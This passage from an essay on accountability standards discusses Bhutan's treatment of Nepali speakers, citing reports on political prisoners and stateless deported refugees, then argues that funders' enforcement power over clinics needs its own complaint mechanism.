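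Bhutan is again the hardest case. Its treatment of Nepali speakers would have failed at least three of the four standards, but a government that decides who counts as a citizen can also decide whose complaints to hear. Human Rights Watch's *UN Experts Find Bhutan Illegally Holding Political Prisoners* (2025) reports that a UN working group found that Bhutan had jailed people for life for expressing their political opinions. Campaigners had identified at least 37 political prisoners in 2023, five of whom had since completed their sentences and left prison. *Bhutanese deported from the US again face statelessness* (Pandey, 2025) reports that neither Bhutan nor Nepal would accept as citizens a group of refugees deported from the United States.

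A standard without enforcement did little for these people. A funder has more power over a clinic because it can withhold the next payment if hill patients are left out. The funder could also use that power to push its own priorities, so the clinic's panel needs a way to complain about the funder too.
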